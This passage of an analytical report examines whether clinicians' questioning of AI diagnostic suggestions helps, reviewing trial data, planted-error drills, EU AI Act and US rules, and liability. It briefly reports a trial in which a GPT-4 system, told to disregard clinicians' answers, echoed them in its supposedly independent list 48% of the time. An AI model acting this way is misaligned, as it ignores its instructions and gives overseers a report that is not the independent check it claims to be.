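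A hospital could measure detection itself by combining prompts with the planted errors of a reliance drill. It could randomly assign clinicians to see prompts on either 5% or 20% of suggestions, with a prompt on every planted error in both groups. If the model is right and clinicians catch half of errors without a prompt, the 5% group would catch about 73% of planted errors and the 20% group about 61%. Detecting that difference would take about 225 planted errors per group. With 50 clinicians in each group and one planted error per thousand suggestions, the hospital would have enough in less than five weeks, but it would need to continue for months to see whether attention kept falling.

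## Does more questioning help when the AI is more accurate than the clinician?

More questioning can help, but only if clinicians reject very few correct suggestions. In several recent experiments, clinicians did better with AI than without it but worse than the AI alone, largely because they rejected good advice.

### The break-even condition

Suppose a hospital introduces a drill or prompt. Let *p* be the AI's error rate, *h* the share of its errors that clinicians newly correct, and *a* the share of its correct suggestions that they newly overturn, ending with a wrong decision. If all mistakes are equally harmful, the extra questioning helps only when

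*ph* > (1 − *p*)*a*.

If an AI makes 10,000 suggestions with an error rate of 2%, and clinicians correct 40% of its errors (*h* = 40%), they correct 80 of 200 errors. They cancel that gain if they also overturn 80 of the 9,800 correct suggestions, or about 0.8%. At an error rate of 10%, they correct 400 errors and would have to overturn 400 of the 9,000 correct suggestions, or about 4.4%, to cancel the gain.

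Mistakes are rarely equally harmful. If following a wrong suggestion does *k* times as much harm as overturning a correct one, the limit on *a* is *k* times as high. The table gives the limit when *h* is 40%.

| AI error rate | Equal harms | Following a wrong suggestion is 5 times as harmful | Overturning a correct one is 5 times as harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.8% | 4.1% | 0.16% |
| 10% | 4.4% | 22% | 0.9% |

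In Festor's intensive care simulation, physicians said they would stop 83% of unsafe recommendations and 29% of safe ones. If stopping a safe dose were as harmful as following an unsafe one, this would be better than accepting every recommendation only if more than 26% were unsafe. But a physician who stops a safe dose may well prescribe another safe one. If following an unsafe dose is ten times as harmful as stopping a safe one, the threshold falls to 3.4%.

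Extra questioning can also help more with one kind of suggestion than with another from the same system. Imagine 10,000 mammograms, 60 of them showing cancer, and an AI system that marks 500 as suspicious, including 50 of the cancers. Suppose a missed cancer is as harmful as 100 needless recalls. If questioning the unmarked images finds four of the ten cancers the AI missed, that justifies up to 400 needless recalls. If questioning the marked images avoids 180 of the 450 needless recalls but leads readers to dismiss two real cancers, it does more harm than good, because missing two cancers is as harmful as 200 needless recalls. A hospital with this system should encourage readers to search unmarked images but be wary of encouraging them to dismiss marks.

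Experiments tend to make questioning look more useful than it would be at work, because researchers need plenty of AI errors to study. *Effect of Artificial Intelligence Helpfulness and Uncertainty on Cognitive Interactions with Pharmacists* (Tsai, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested a system that checks whether the pills in a bottle match the prescription. The system was 98.46% accurate, but the researchers added errors to lower its accuracy to 79%. With an *h* of 40%, the gain from questioning would be cancelled in the experiment if pharmacists newly overturned 10.6% of correct suggestions. At the system's real error rate, newly overturning just 0.6% would cancel it.

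### How accurate AI and clinicians are now

In October 2026, Microsoft published a study of MAI-DxO in *Science*. The system simulates a panel of medical experts to decide what to ask, which tests to order and when to settle on a diagnosis. According to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026), it correctly diagnosed 83% of 304 very hard cases from *The New England Journal of Medicine*. Physicians scored 36% with textbooks and online references, and 22% without them. On more typical emergency department cases, the system scored 80% and physicians 47%.

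In the simulation that Nori, Daswani and colleagues describe in *SDBench*, the system or physician starts with a short summary that doesn't reveal the diagnosis. A separate program answers questions and returns test results from the full case, inventing a realistic result if the case doesn't contain one. Another program marks the final diagnosis on a five-point scale, with four or five counting as correct.

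The physicians in the comparison were generalists working alone, whereas a hospital would probably refer many of the harder patients to specialists. The study also didn't measure patient outcomes. But the gap on the emergency cases is harder to dismiss, because those cases are closer to a generalist's ordinary work.

Another 2026 study in *Science* found a smaller gap. Researchers at Harvard Medical School and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center tested an OpenAI model on real emergency department cases, at stages from triage to admission, according to Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026). Semafor's *AI outperforms doctors in ER diagnoses* (2026) reports that the model gave a correct or nearly correct diagnosis in 67% of cases, compared with 55% for physicians.

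These results suggest a limit to what questioning can achieve. If physicians solve 36% of hard cases, and the AI's errors fall on cases of average difficulty, physicians who relied on their own judgement could correct about 36% of those errors, but they would also replace about 64% of the AI's correct answers with wrong ones. They would probably correct fewer errors than that, because cases that are hard for the AI are often hard for people too.

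*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* found signs of this overlap. The AI was wrong in 51 of 140 consultations in which physicians could see its suggestions, and their diagnosis matched the wrong suggestion in 56.9% of those 51. In a comparison group that never saw the suggestions, the figure was 40.4%. The difference could be due to chance. If it is real, removing the AI's influence would have stopped physicians from matching its wrong suggestion in only about one in six of the 51 consultations.

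### Clinicians and AI working together

In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues tested two ways for clinicians to work with a customised version of GPT-4. Seventy US clinicians diagnosed up to six written cases in an hour. One group saw the AI's analysis first, while the other recorded their own answers before consulting it. In both groups, the AI could compare its reasoning with the clinician's, list where they disagreed and criticise each diagnosis.

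Clinicians scored 75% with conventional resources, 85% when the AI went first and 82% when it went second. The 3-point difference between the last two could easily be due to chance, but the AI-first group scored 8.9 points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps, the parts that would most affect a patient's care. The AI alone averaged 87% (the abstract gives 90%, close to the AI's median score).

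Among clinicians who answered first, consulting the AI raised the score for those parts in 52 cases and lowered it in 12. Asking for the clinician's answer first also unexpectedly affected the AI. In a sample of cases, the AI's supposedly independent list included all three of the clinician's diagnoses 48% of the time, compared with 3% when the AI went first, even though the model was instructed to disregard the clinician's answers. A safer design would generate the AI's analysis before giving the model access to the clinician's answers.

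In the earlier trial, which used the same cases, an ordinary version of GPT-4 barely helped the 50 physicians. Everett and colleagues attribute the improvement to their collaborative design, since the AI alone did about equally well in both trials. But greater familiarity with AI may explain part of the improvement, since 32% of participants in the earlier trial had never used generative AI, compared with 8% in the later one.

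Other recent studies show more directly how often clinicians reject correct advice. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, had 46 physicians answer dermatology questions alone and then with CORA, a language model that cites passages from guidelines and a textbook. With CORA, physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones. When they were wrong and CORA was right, they adopted its answer 64.3% of the time and rejected it in the other 61 cases.

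The opposite error was less common, because CORA was wrong when the physician was right in only 48 decisions. Physicians switched to the wrong answer in 17 of them. A prompt that stopped all 17 switches would therefore have prevented fewer errors than one that persuaded physicians to accept a third of the 61 correct suggestions they had rejected.

Roser, Meinikheim and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence*, found a similar imbalance among 22 endoscopists looking for early cancer in videos of the oesophagus. Of the 1,034 AI-assisted decisions in the published counts, the endoscopists were right and the AI wrong in 55, while the AI was right and the endoscopists wrong in 165. In interviews, they often could not give a specific reason for disregarding the AI beyond saying that it "did not feel right".

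In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, Yi, Chae and colleagues (2026) had 13 clinicians diagnose 100 eardrum images, first alone and then three months later with AI. The clinicians' first diagnosis differed from the AI's in 499 assessments. In the 104 where they rejected the AI's suggestion, only 31.7% of their diagnoses were right, compared with more than 95% where they accepted it. Professors were more accurate than senior residents when working alone, but they accepted the AI's suggestions least often and were less accurate than the senior residents when using it.

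| Study and clinicians | Clinicians alone | Clinicians with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everett: hospital and family doctors | 75% | 82–85% | 87% |
| Chanda: dermatology physicians | 71% | 83% | 88% |
| Roser: endoscopists | 69% | 74% | 85% |
| Yi: ear professors | 79% | 90% | 95% |
| Yi: senior residents | 65% | 94% | 95% |

The ear study may overstate the AI's accuracy. Two ear specialists decided the correct answers from the images alone, and the AI had learned from labels produced the same way. The researchers also discarded any image on which the two specialists disagreed, which probably removed many of the cases where a clinician had good reason to doubt the AI.

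Not all clinicians rely too little on AI. *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* found that participants, most of them nurses, accepted half of the incorrect recommendations. It contrasts this with a 2025 study by Küper and colleagues in which 223 dermatologists relied little on AI. A prompt that helps the nurses could harm patients if a hospital also gave it to the dermatologists.

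In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023) investigated why people combine their judgement with an AI's so poorly. They had 180 radiologists read chest X-rays with and without AI predictions. The predictions were more accurate than nearly two-thirds of the radiologists, but on average they did not improve diagnostic quality. They improved it when the AI was confident and reduced it when the AI was uncertain.

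The radiologists gave the AI's predictions too little weight compared with their own judgement. They also treated the two as independent evidence, although both came partly from the same image. If a faint shadow misleads both the radiologist and the AI, their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. More scepticism would make radiologists undervalue the AI even more, but it might help those who take its agreement as confirmation.

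### Should clinicians still review every suggestion?

Roser and colleagues suggest that the need to scrutinise AI decisions "might need reconsideration" as systems improve. They estimate that blind trust would have led to correct assessments in about 16% more cases in their study, but they leave out the 55 decisions in which endoscopists were right and the AI was wrong. Including these reduces the gain to 10.6 percentage points, still nearly twice what the AI added to the endoscopists' accuracy.

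Agarwal and colleagues reach a related conclusion from their model of how radiologists use AI. Unless radiologists can learn to combine the AI's information with their own properly, most cases should go to either the AI or a radiologist working alone, because a radiologist with AI help takes longer and often does no better.

This argument fits narrow tasks, such as matching pills to a prescription, in which the clinician and the AI have the same information and the hospital has measured how often each is wrong. It fits X-ray reading less well if the radiologist has information about the patient that the AI lacks. In Agarwal's experiment, the patient's clinical history, which the AI didn't have, improved radiologists' diagnoses.

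Clinicians will have less reason to review AI suggestions for missing context once AI systems can read the whole record. MAI-DxO already requests patient history and test results. But someone still has to examine the patient and record the findings correctly. In KSL's *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor* (2026), Dominic King, who leads Microsoft AI's health unit, made a similar point about older tests of medical AI: "No patient ever came to see me with a nice summary."

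Even when the AI is better at diagnosis, a clinician can check the facts it cites about a patient. In Everett's trial, the AI said that a patient with a temperature of 99.6°F had a fever, and a participant pointed out that the case did not report one. Finding this mistake only required reading the case. For open-ended diagnosis, asking clinicians to check facts is easier to justify than asking them to overrule the AI's reasoning whenever they would have reached a different answer.

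Another argument for review is that AI may fail on unusual patients. *Alignment Between Cardiologists and AI-Driven Diagnostic Systems* found that an AI system and clinicians disagreed more often about heart scans from patients with several risk factors or established coronary disease, but this does not show which of them was right. In the Microsoft results, the system did far better than generalists on very unusual cases, which suggests that rarity alone is a poor reason to distrust AI. The argument is stronger for patients unlike those in the AI's training data, such as children assessed by a system trained on adults.

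Questioning the AI has drawbacks for these patients too. Cardiologists in the same study most often said they would respond to a disagreement by ordering more investigations, and many said they would also seek a second opinion. Extra tests may be worthwhile when the AI's error rate is high, but when the rate is 2%, most of them would follow up a correct suggestion.

An AI system can also become less accurate when a hospital buys a new scanner or starts treating different patients. Clinicians can't reliably detect this by reviewing every suggestion. If the error rate doubled from 2% to 4%, a clinician who receives 50 suggestions a day would get two wrong ones instead of one and might miss both. An independent audit of 1,000 randomly chosen suggestions would find about 40 errors instead of 20, enough to show that the error rate had risen.

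Accountability is a reason to involve a person even when the AI is more accurate. Patients may want someone who can explain a decision, take their wishes into account and answer for the result. This matters most for choices such as whether to have risky surgery, where the right answer depends partly on what the patient values. But *From model failure to system harm* cites work arguing that a clinician's presence is not enough unless they have the knowledge, time and authority to intervene. A clinician who has to sign 200 suggestions a day is answerable for them but has no realistic chance to judge them.

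For narrow tasks where the AI's measured error rate is low, the evidence favours replacing some case-by-case review with audits, although clinicians would lose some practice. In open-ended diagnosis, clinicians should keep reviewing the AI's suggestions, but concentrate on whether it has the right facts and whether its plan suits the patient.

### What a drill or prompt should score

A drill that counts only caught errors rewards clinicians for rejecting every suggestion. Suppose a prompt raises the share of AI errors that clinicians correct from 40% to 60%, but also raises the share of correct suggestions they overturn from 3% to 5%. The table shows the effect on 10,000 suggestions.

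| AI error rate | Additional errors corrected | Additional correct suggestions overturned | Net change in correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1,000 | 100 | +900 |
| 10% | 200 | 180 | +20 |
| 2% | 40 | 196 | −156 |

At an AI error rate of 50%, as in the trials by Qazi's group, this prompt looks excellent. At an error rate of 2%, the prompt does almost five times as much harm as good, if all mistakes are equally harmful. Before adopting a prompt, a hospital should recalculate its effect using the error rate of its own AI system and its own judgement of how harmful each kind of mistake is.

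Chanda and colleagues used two measures that could serve as scores in a training exercise. Relative AI reliance is how often clinicians switch to the AI's answer when they were wrong and the AI is right. Relative self-reliance is how often they keep their own answer when they were right and the AI is wrong. Ideally both would be 100%. Someone who accepts every AI answer would score 100% on AI reliance and zero on self-reliance, and someone who never changes an answer would score the reverse.

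Both measures require the clinician's answer without the AI's help, so they suit stored cases better than live work. In a live drill, the hospital could check whether the final decision was right, both for planted errors and for a reviewed sample of ordinary suggestions. Counting rejected suggestions would not be enough, because a clinician can reject one wrong diagnosis and replace it with another.

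A trial needs far more cases to measure how often clinicians overturn correct suggestions than to measure how often they catch wrong ones. It would need fewer than 30 planted errors per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the catch rate from 30% to 70%. If 2% of the AI's suggestions were wrong, overturning 3.8% of the correct ones instead of 3% would cancel that gain, and detecting this increase would take about 8,000 correct suggestions per group. An experiment with six cases per physician could therefore easily miss the increase even if it detected the better catch rate.

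Scoring both kinds of decision would also show whether a prompt improves judgement or just makes clinicians more or less willing to accept advice. In Chanda's experiment, physicians had to rate whether each citation supported CORA's answer before they could revise their own. When they judged that at least one did, they adopted correct advice 76.9% of the time, compared with 34.0% when they judged that none did. But when CORA was wrong and physicians had started with the right answer, they abandoned it in 15 of 23 cases if they saw support in a citation, and in 2 of 25 if they saw none.

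These numbers are small, and the researchers did not randomly assign good and bad citations. But a wrong answer can come with a relevant passage that does not prove it, and rating the passages did not reliably stop physicians from being misled. A better prompt might have clinicians identify the sentence that rules out their original answer, and a trial could test whether this reduces these switches without making physicians reject more correct advice.

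## Do laws or hospitals require any of this?

Mostly they don't. The European Union's AI Act requires makers of medical AI to help users stay aware of automation bias, and hospitals to have competent people oversee the system. But these duties will not apply to most medical AI until August 2028, and even then the Act will not require hospitals to test whether clinicians catch AI errors. US rules contain less on how clinicians should check AI, and most official guidance there is voluntary.

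### What the EU AI Act requires

The AI Act, in force since August 2024, applies its main requirements to systems it classes as high-risk. Dennstädt, Hastings and colleagues (2026), in *The EU AI Act*, expect these systems to include many diagnostic tools, decision-support systems and triage algorithms. Three of the Act's articles affect how clinicians check AI suggestions.

| Article | Who must act | What they must do | Applies from |
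|---|---|---|---|
| 4, AI literacy | Maker and hospital | Take measures to support their staff's AI literacy | February 2025, weakened in July 2026 |
| 14, human oversight | Maker | Design the system so that people can oversee it effectively and stay aware of automation bias | August 2028 for most medical AI |
| 26, duties of users | Hospital | Follow the maker's instructions, monitor the system and assign competent people to oversee it | August 2028 for most medical AI |

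In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the high-risk duties, partly because technical standards were late. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, gives the new date as 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, which include medical devices. The duties apply earlier, from 2 December 2027, to a separate list of high-risk uses that includes emergency triage. Older advice may therefore be wrong, such as that of Dennstädt and colleagues, who in June 2026 told hospitals to be ready by August 2026.

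The wording of the oversight duties seems unchanged. *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an independent guide, lists 11 changes to the Act, none of which affects Article 14 or 26.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires the maker of a high-risk system to design it so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. They must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, which the article mentions by name.

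A maker might try to meet that last requirement with a paragraph in the manual. This would tell users about the bias but probably wouldn't help them much in resisting it, since a warning alone didn't prepare most of the Berlin students for the aid's first miss. Article 14 requires oversight to be effective, and a regulator could argue that it isn't if users routinely miss errors. But the Act doesn't say how to measure effectiveness.

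Technical standards might eventually require some of this. Makers that follow the EU's harmonised standards are legally presumed to comply with the Act, but by October 2026 only one of the standards for high-risk AI had appeared, on quality management. A future standard could require makers to plant errors in a test version and count how many of them users caught, so that complying with Article 14 through the standard would involve measuring performance. If it required only a warning, hospitals would have to find out for themselves whether the warning worked.

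Under Article 26, hospitals themselves must assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority" and give them the support they need. A hospital that gives doctors only a few seconds to review each suggestion would struggle to show that it provides this support. Fines for breaking the rules on high-risk systems can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. Dennstädt and colleagues cite an EU-commissioned study in which only 26% of hospital representatives felt ready for the Act.

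The article doesn't specify how a hospital should establish competence. The hospital could accept a course certificate, but testing clinicians on stored cases with known AI errors would provide far better evidence. A live drill might create a legal problem, because the hospital would be altering the output of a system that it must use according to the maker's instructions. Getting the maker's agreement first would be sensible.

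Article 4 covers all AI systems, whatever their risk. It originally required makers and hospitals to ensure that staff had a sufficient level of AI literacy. Since 27 July 2026, they have only had to take measures to support it. According to the amending regulation, the stricter duty did not suit every organisation and added to the burden on smaller companies. The law firm Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force* says the Act no longer requires a specific level of literacy. A hospital could probably comply by offering a half-hour workshop, even if staff caught no more errors afterwards. Article 26 will set a higher standard for staff who oversee high-risk systems, because it still requires them to be competent.

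Articles 14 and 26 may not apply at all to some clinical AI. A program that only transcribes consultations or drafts routine letters may not count as a medical device, although a mistake in a draft can still harm a patient. The 2026 amendment also allows the European Commission to limit specific duties where product laws such as the medical device rules already give equivalent protection. The Commission cannot lower the overall level of protection, but it could change how Article 14 applies to some devices.

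Hospitals have no duty equivalent to the EU's compulsory retraining of airport screeners who miss too many planted threats.

### Duties and advice in the United States

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates AI that meets the legal definition of a medical device. The US has no national policy for other AI, according to the Minnesota Medical Association's *MMA AI Task Force Summary Report and Recommendations* (2026), and some decision-support software does not meet that definition.

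A 2016 federal law created part of the gap. It excludes certain decision-support software from FDA regulation if, among other conditions, the maker intends clinicians to be able to review the basis for the software's recommendations rather than rely mainly on them. The law doesn't require anyone to check whether clinicians still review that basis after several hundred correct suggestions.

*Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports that the FDA is considering whether AI-enabled devices need a new regulatory framework. AdvaMed, the device makers' trade group, wants the agency to keep its current approach and avoid monitoring requirements that add burdens regardless of a product's risk. Hospitals generally want developers and vendors to be responsible for monitoring performance. But a vendor that monitors only its own system's accuracy would not learn how many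 errors clinicians fail to catch.

Some US rules do bind clinicians and hospitals:

- Texas has required practitioners to review records created with AI since September 2025.
- California requires a notice on AI-written messages that give patients clinical information, but waives it if a licensed provider has read and reviewed the message.
- A federal anti-discrimination rule requires physicians to make "reasonable efforts" to identify and reduce discriminatory harm from algorithms, according to the American Medical Association (AMA), the largest US physicians' group.
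- Federal rules require doctors who interpret mammograms to read at least 960 examinations every two years, but do not say how many they must read without AI.

None of these rules measures how well clinicians check. A doctor who reads an AI-drafted message and overlooks a wrong dose has still reviewed it, so in California the patient could receive the error without the notice.

The issue brief from the federal agency AHRQ recommends, but does not require, that hospitals teach clinicians an AI tool's known limitations, when to rely on it or question it, and how to intervene when its output conflicts with their judgement. Hospitals may need to include this training in induction and continuing education. The brief also recommends adding AI categories to incident reports and comparing a tool's actual performance with the vendor's figures.

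AHRQ takes some of these ideas from aviation, where autopilots initially led pilots to miss warnings, trust the automation too much and lose manual skill. It says research, redesign and training reduced those problems. Its guidance for hospitals does not include drills with planted errors, a minimum amount of unaided practice or a test of whether the training worked, so a hospital could follow all of it and still not know what share of AI errors its clinicians catch.

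The Joint Commission, which accredits most US hospitals, published guidance on responsible AI use in September 2025 with the Coalition for Health AI, a group of health systems and technology companies. The guidance covers staff training and monitoring after launch, but was voluntary when published.

### What hospitals do in practice

Some hospitals have started to act without being legally required to, though the published accounts contain few figures. *Hospitals face a new AI dilemma* (Diaz, 2026) reports that hospitals are introducing safeguards to preserve physicians' skills and independent judgement. Banner Health, a US hospital system, scrutinises every AI tool before it reaches trainees, according to *The AI blind spot reckoning in academic medicine* (Dyrda, 2026). This review lets a hospital withhold a tool until trainees can do the task alone. AI-free periods would serve a similar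 purpose for tools that trainees already use, but no trial has shown how long they should be.

Duke Health in North Carolina has a programme that evaluates AI tools and monitors them in use (Duke Health, 2026). Its chief health information officer, Eric Poon, has asked which skills clinicians need to retain. "When the AI is not there, everybody is uncomfortable," he said at a conference, as Tanner reported. The remark suggests that staff at some hospitals already depend on AI, but it doesn't show that their unaided work has become worse.

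Such programmes may be unusual. *AI Deployment Ends Clinician Safety Oversight* (Yesil, 2026) describes a review of 12 studies of clinical AI deployments. Nearly all the projects had involved doctors in development and testing, but none reported a formal way for clinicians to oversee the system after launch. Yesil concludes that oversight ends when the software goes live. The evidence doesn't establish this, because researchers may have left routine hospital procedures out of their reports. The review does suggest that researchers have paid much less attention to oversight after launch than before it.

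A hospital may already have the records it needs to monitor how often staff agree with the AI, but the agreement rate doesn't show whether they catch its errors. Suppose a system makes 10,000 suggestions and 200 of them are wrong. Clinicians who reject only the 200 errors agree with the AI 98% of the time, and so do clinicians who accept all 200 errors and reject 200 correct suggestions.

If clinicians accept AI suggestions at a rate higher than the AI's measured accuracy, they must be accepting some of its errors. For example, if 200 of 10,000 suggestions are wrong and clinicians accept 99.5% of the total, they reject only 50, so they must have accepted at least 150 errors. A hospital can detect this without planting errors as a test, but it needs an independent audit to know the AI's error rate. It would still have to examine individual cases to see which suggestions the clinicians rejected.

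No hospital is publicly known to run drills with planted errors in its clinical AI. Some may do so privately, and a hospital with poor results would have little reason to publish them. The closest known equivalent is the phishing exercise at UC San Diego Health.

### Who is to blame for a missed error?

Many doctors object that duties to check AI make them responsible for errors that the system's design encourages. A maker can build a tool that is usually right, present its suggestions confidently and state in the contract that the clinician makes the final decision. Bettelheim describes a wrongful death case in Alabama in which the developer of a screening tool for heart abnormalities escaped liability because its licence left final medical decisions to doctors.

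The AMA argues that physicians should not have to be the safeguard against patient harm from clinical AI when much of its development and deployment is outside their control, according to *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI* (Vaidya, 2026). For example, a system might recommend a plausible treatment based on incomplete laboratory results, and the physician might have no way to check what data it used. A confirmation prompt would not help in that case, but it would leave a record of the physician confirming the treatment.

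In November 2026, the AMA called for federal and state laws to protect physicians from liability when an AI product they used as intended injures a patient. It wants hospitals, insurers and vendors that require doctors to use a particular product to be responsible for harmful errors, and it wants AI companies to carry adequate insurance. Its framework also targets indemnification clauses in vendors' contracts, which can make a customer pay for claims against the vendor, as Bruce (2026) reports in *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients*.

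The condition that doctors use a product "as intended" could weaken this protection. If the instructions tell the doctor to verify every suggestion, a doctor who accepted a wrong one without checking has arguably not used the product as intended. The protection would then fail where automation bias did the most harm. A law could avoid this by accounting for whether the instructions were realistic given the number of suggestions and the time available.

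Removing doctors' liability entirely would also have a drawback, because the risk of a lawsuit gives them one reason to check AI suggestions. The Federation of State Medical Boards, which represents the bodies that license US doctors, has issued guidance that emphasizes physicians' responsibility. Law360 quotes Glenn Cohen, a Harvard health law professor, who was surprised by this and suggested that hospitals should bear some liability if they buy or introduce AI poorly. Martin Hilbert of the University of California, Davis, told Bettelheim that courts around the country are already holding companies responsible for what their AI systems do.

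Drills and prompt logs could help settle who is at fault. Suppose a doctor receives 200 AI suggestions in a shift and the schedule leaves 40 minutes to review them. That is 12 seconds each, so quick confirmations in the log may reflect the schedule more than the doctor. If clinicians across the department catch planted diagnostic errors in drills but miss wrong doses, the cause is more likely to be how the screen displays doses than widespread carelessness.

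Drills could also show how workload affects doctors' miss rates. A department of 50 doctors with 220 planted errors a year could compare the miss rate for 110 errors planted on quiet days with the rate for 110 planted on busy days. If doctors missed 20% on quiet days and 40% on busy days, the difference would be very unlikely to be due to chance. The hospital could then hire more staff or reduce the number of AI suggestions.

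The same records might protect a doctor in court. Negligence law generally compares a doctor's conduct with that of competent colleagues, so evidence that most of them miss the same kind of error would support the doctor's defence. But that evidence could also show that the hospital knew about the problem and did nothing, which gives hospitals a reason not to run the drill. If managers alone control the logs, they can blame a doctor for clicking through in two seconds and leave out the workload that explains it. Doctors would have more reason to accept drills if the hospital agreed in advance to share the full records with them and to report problems with the product to its maker.
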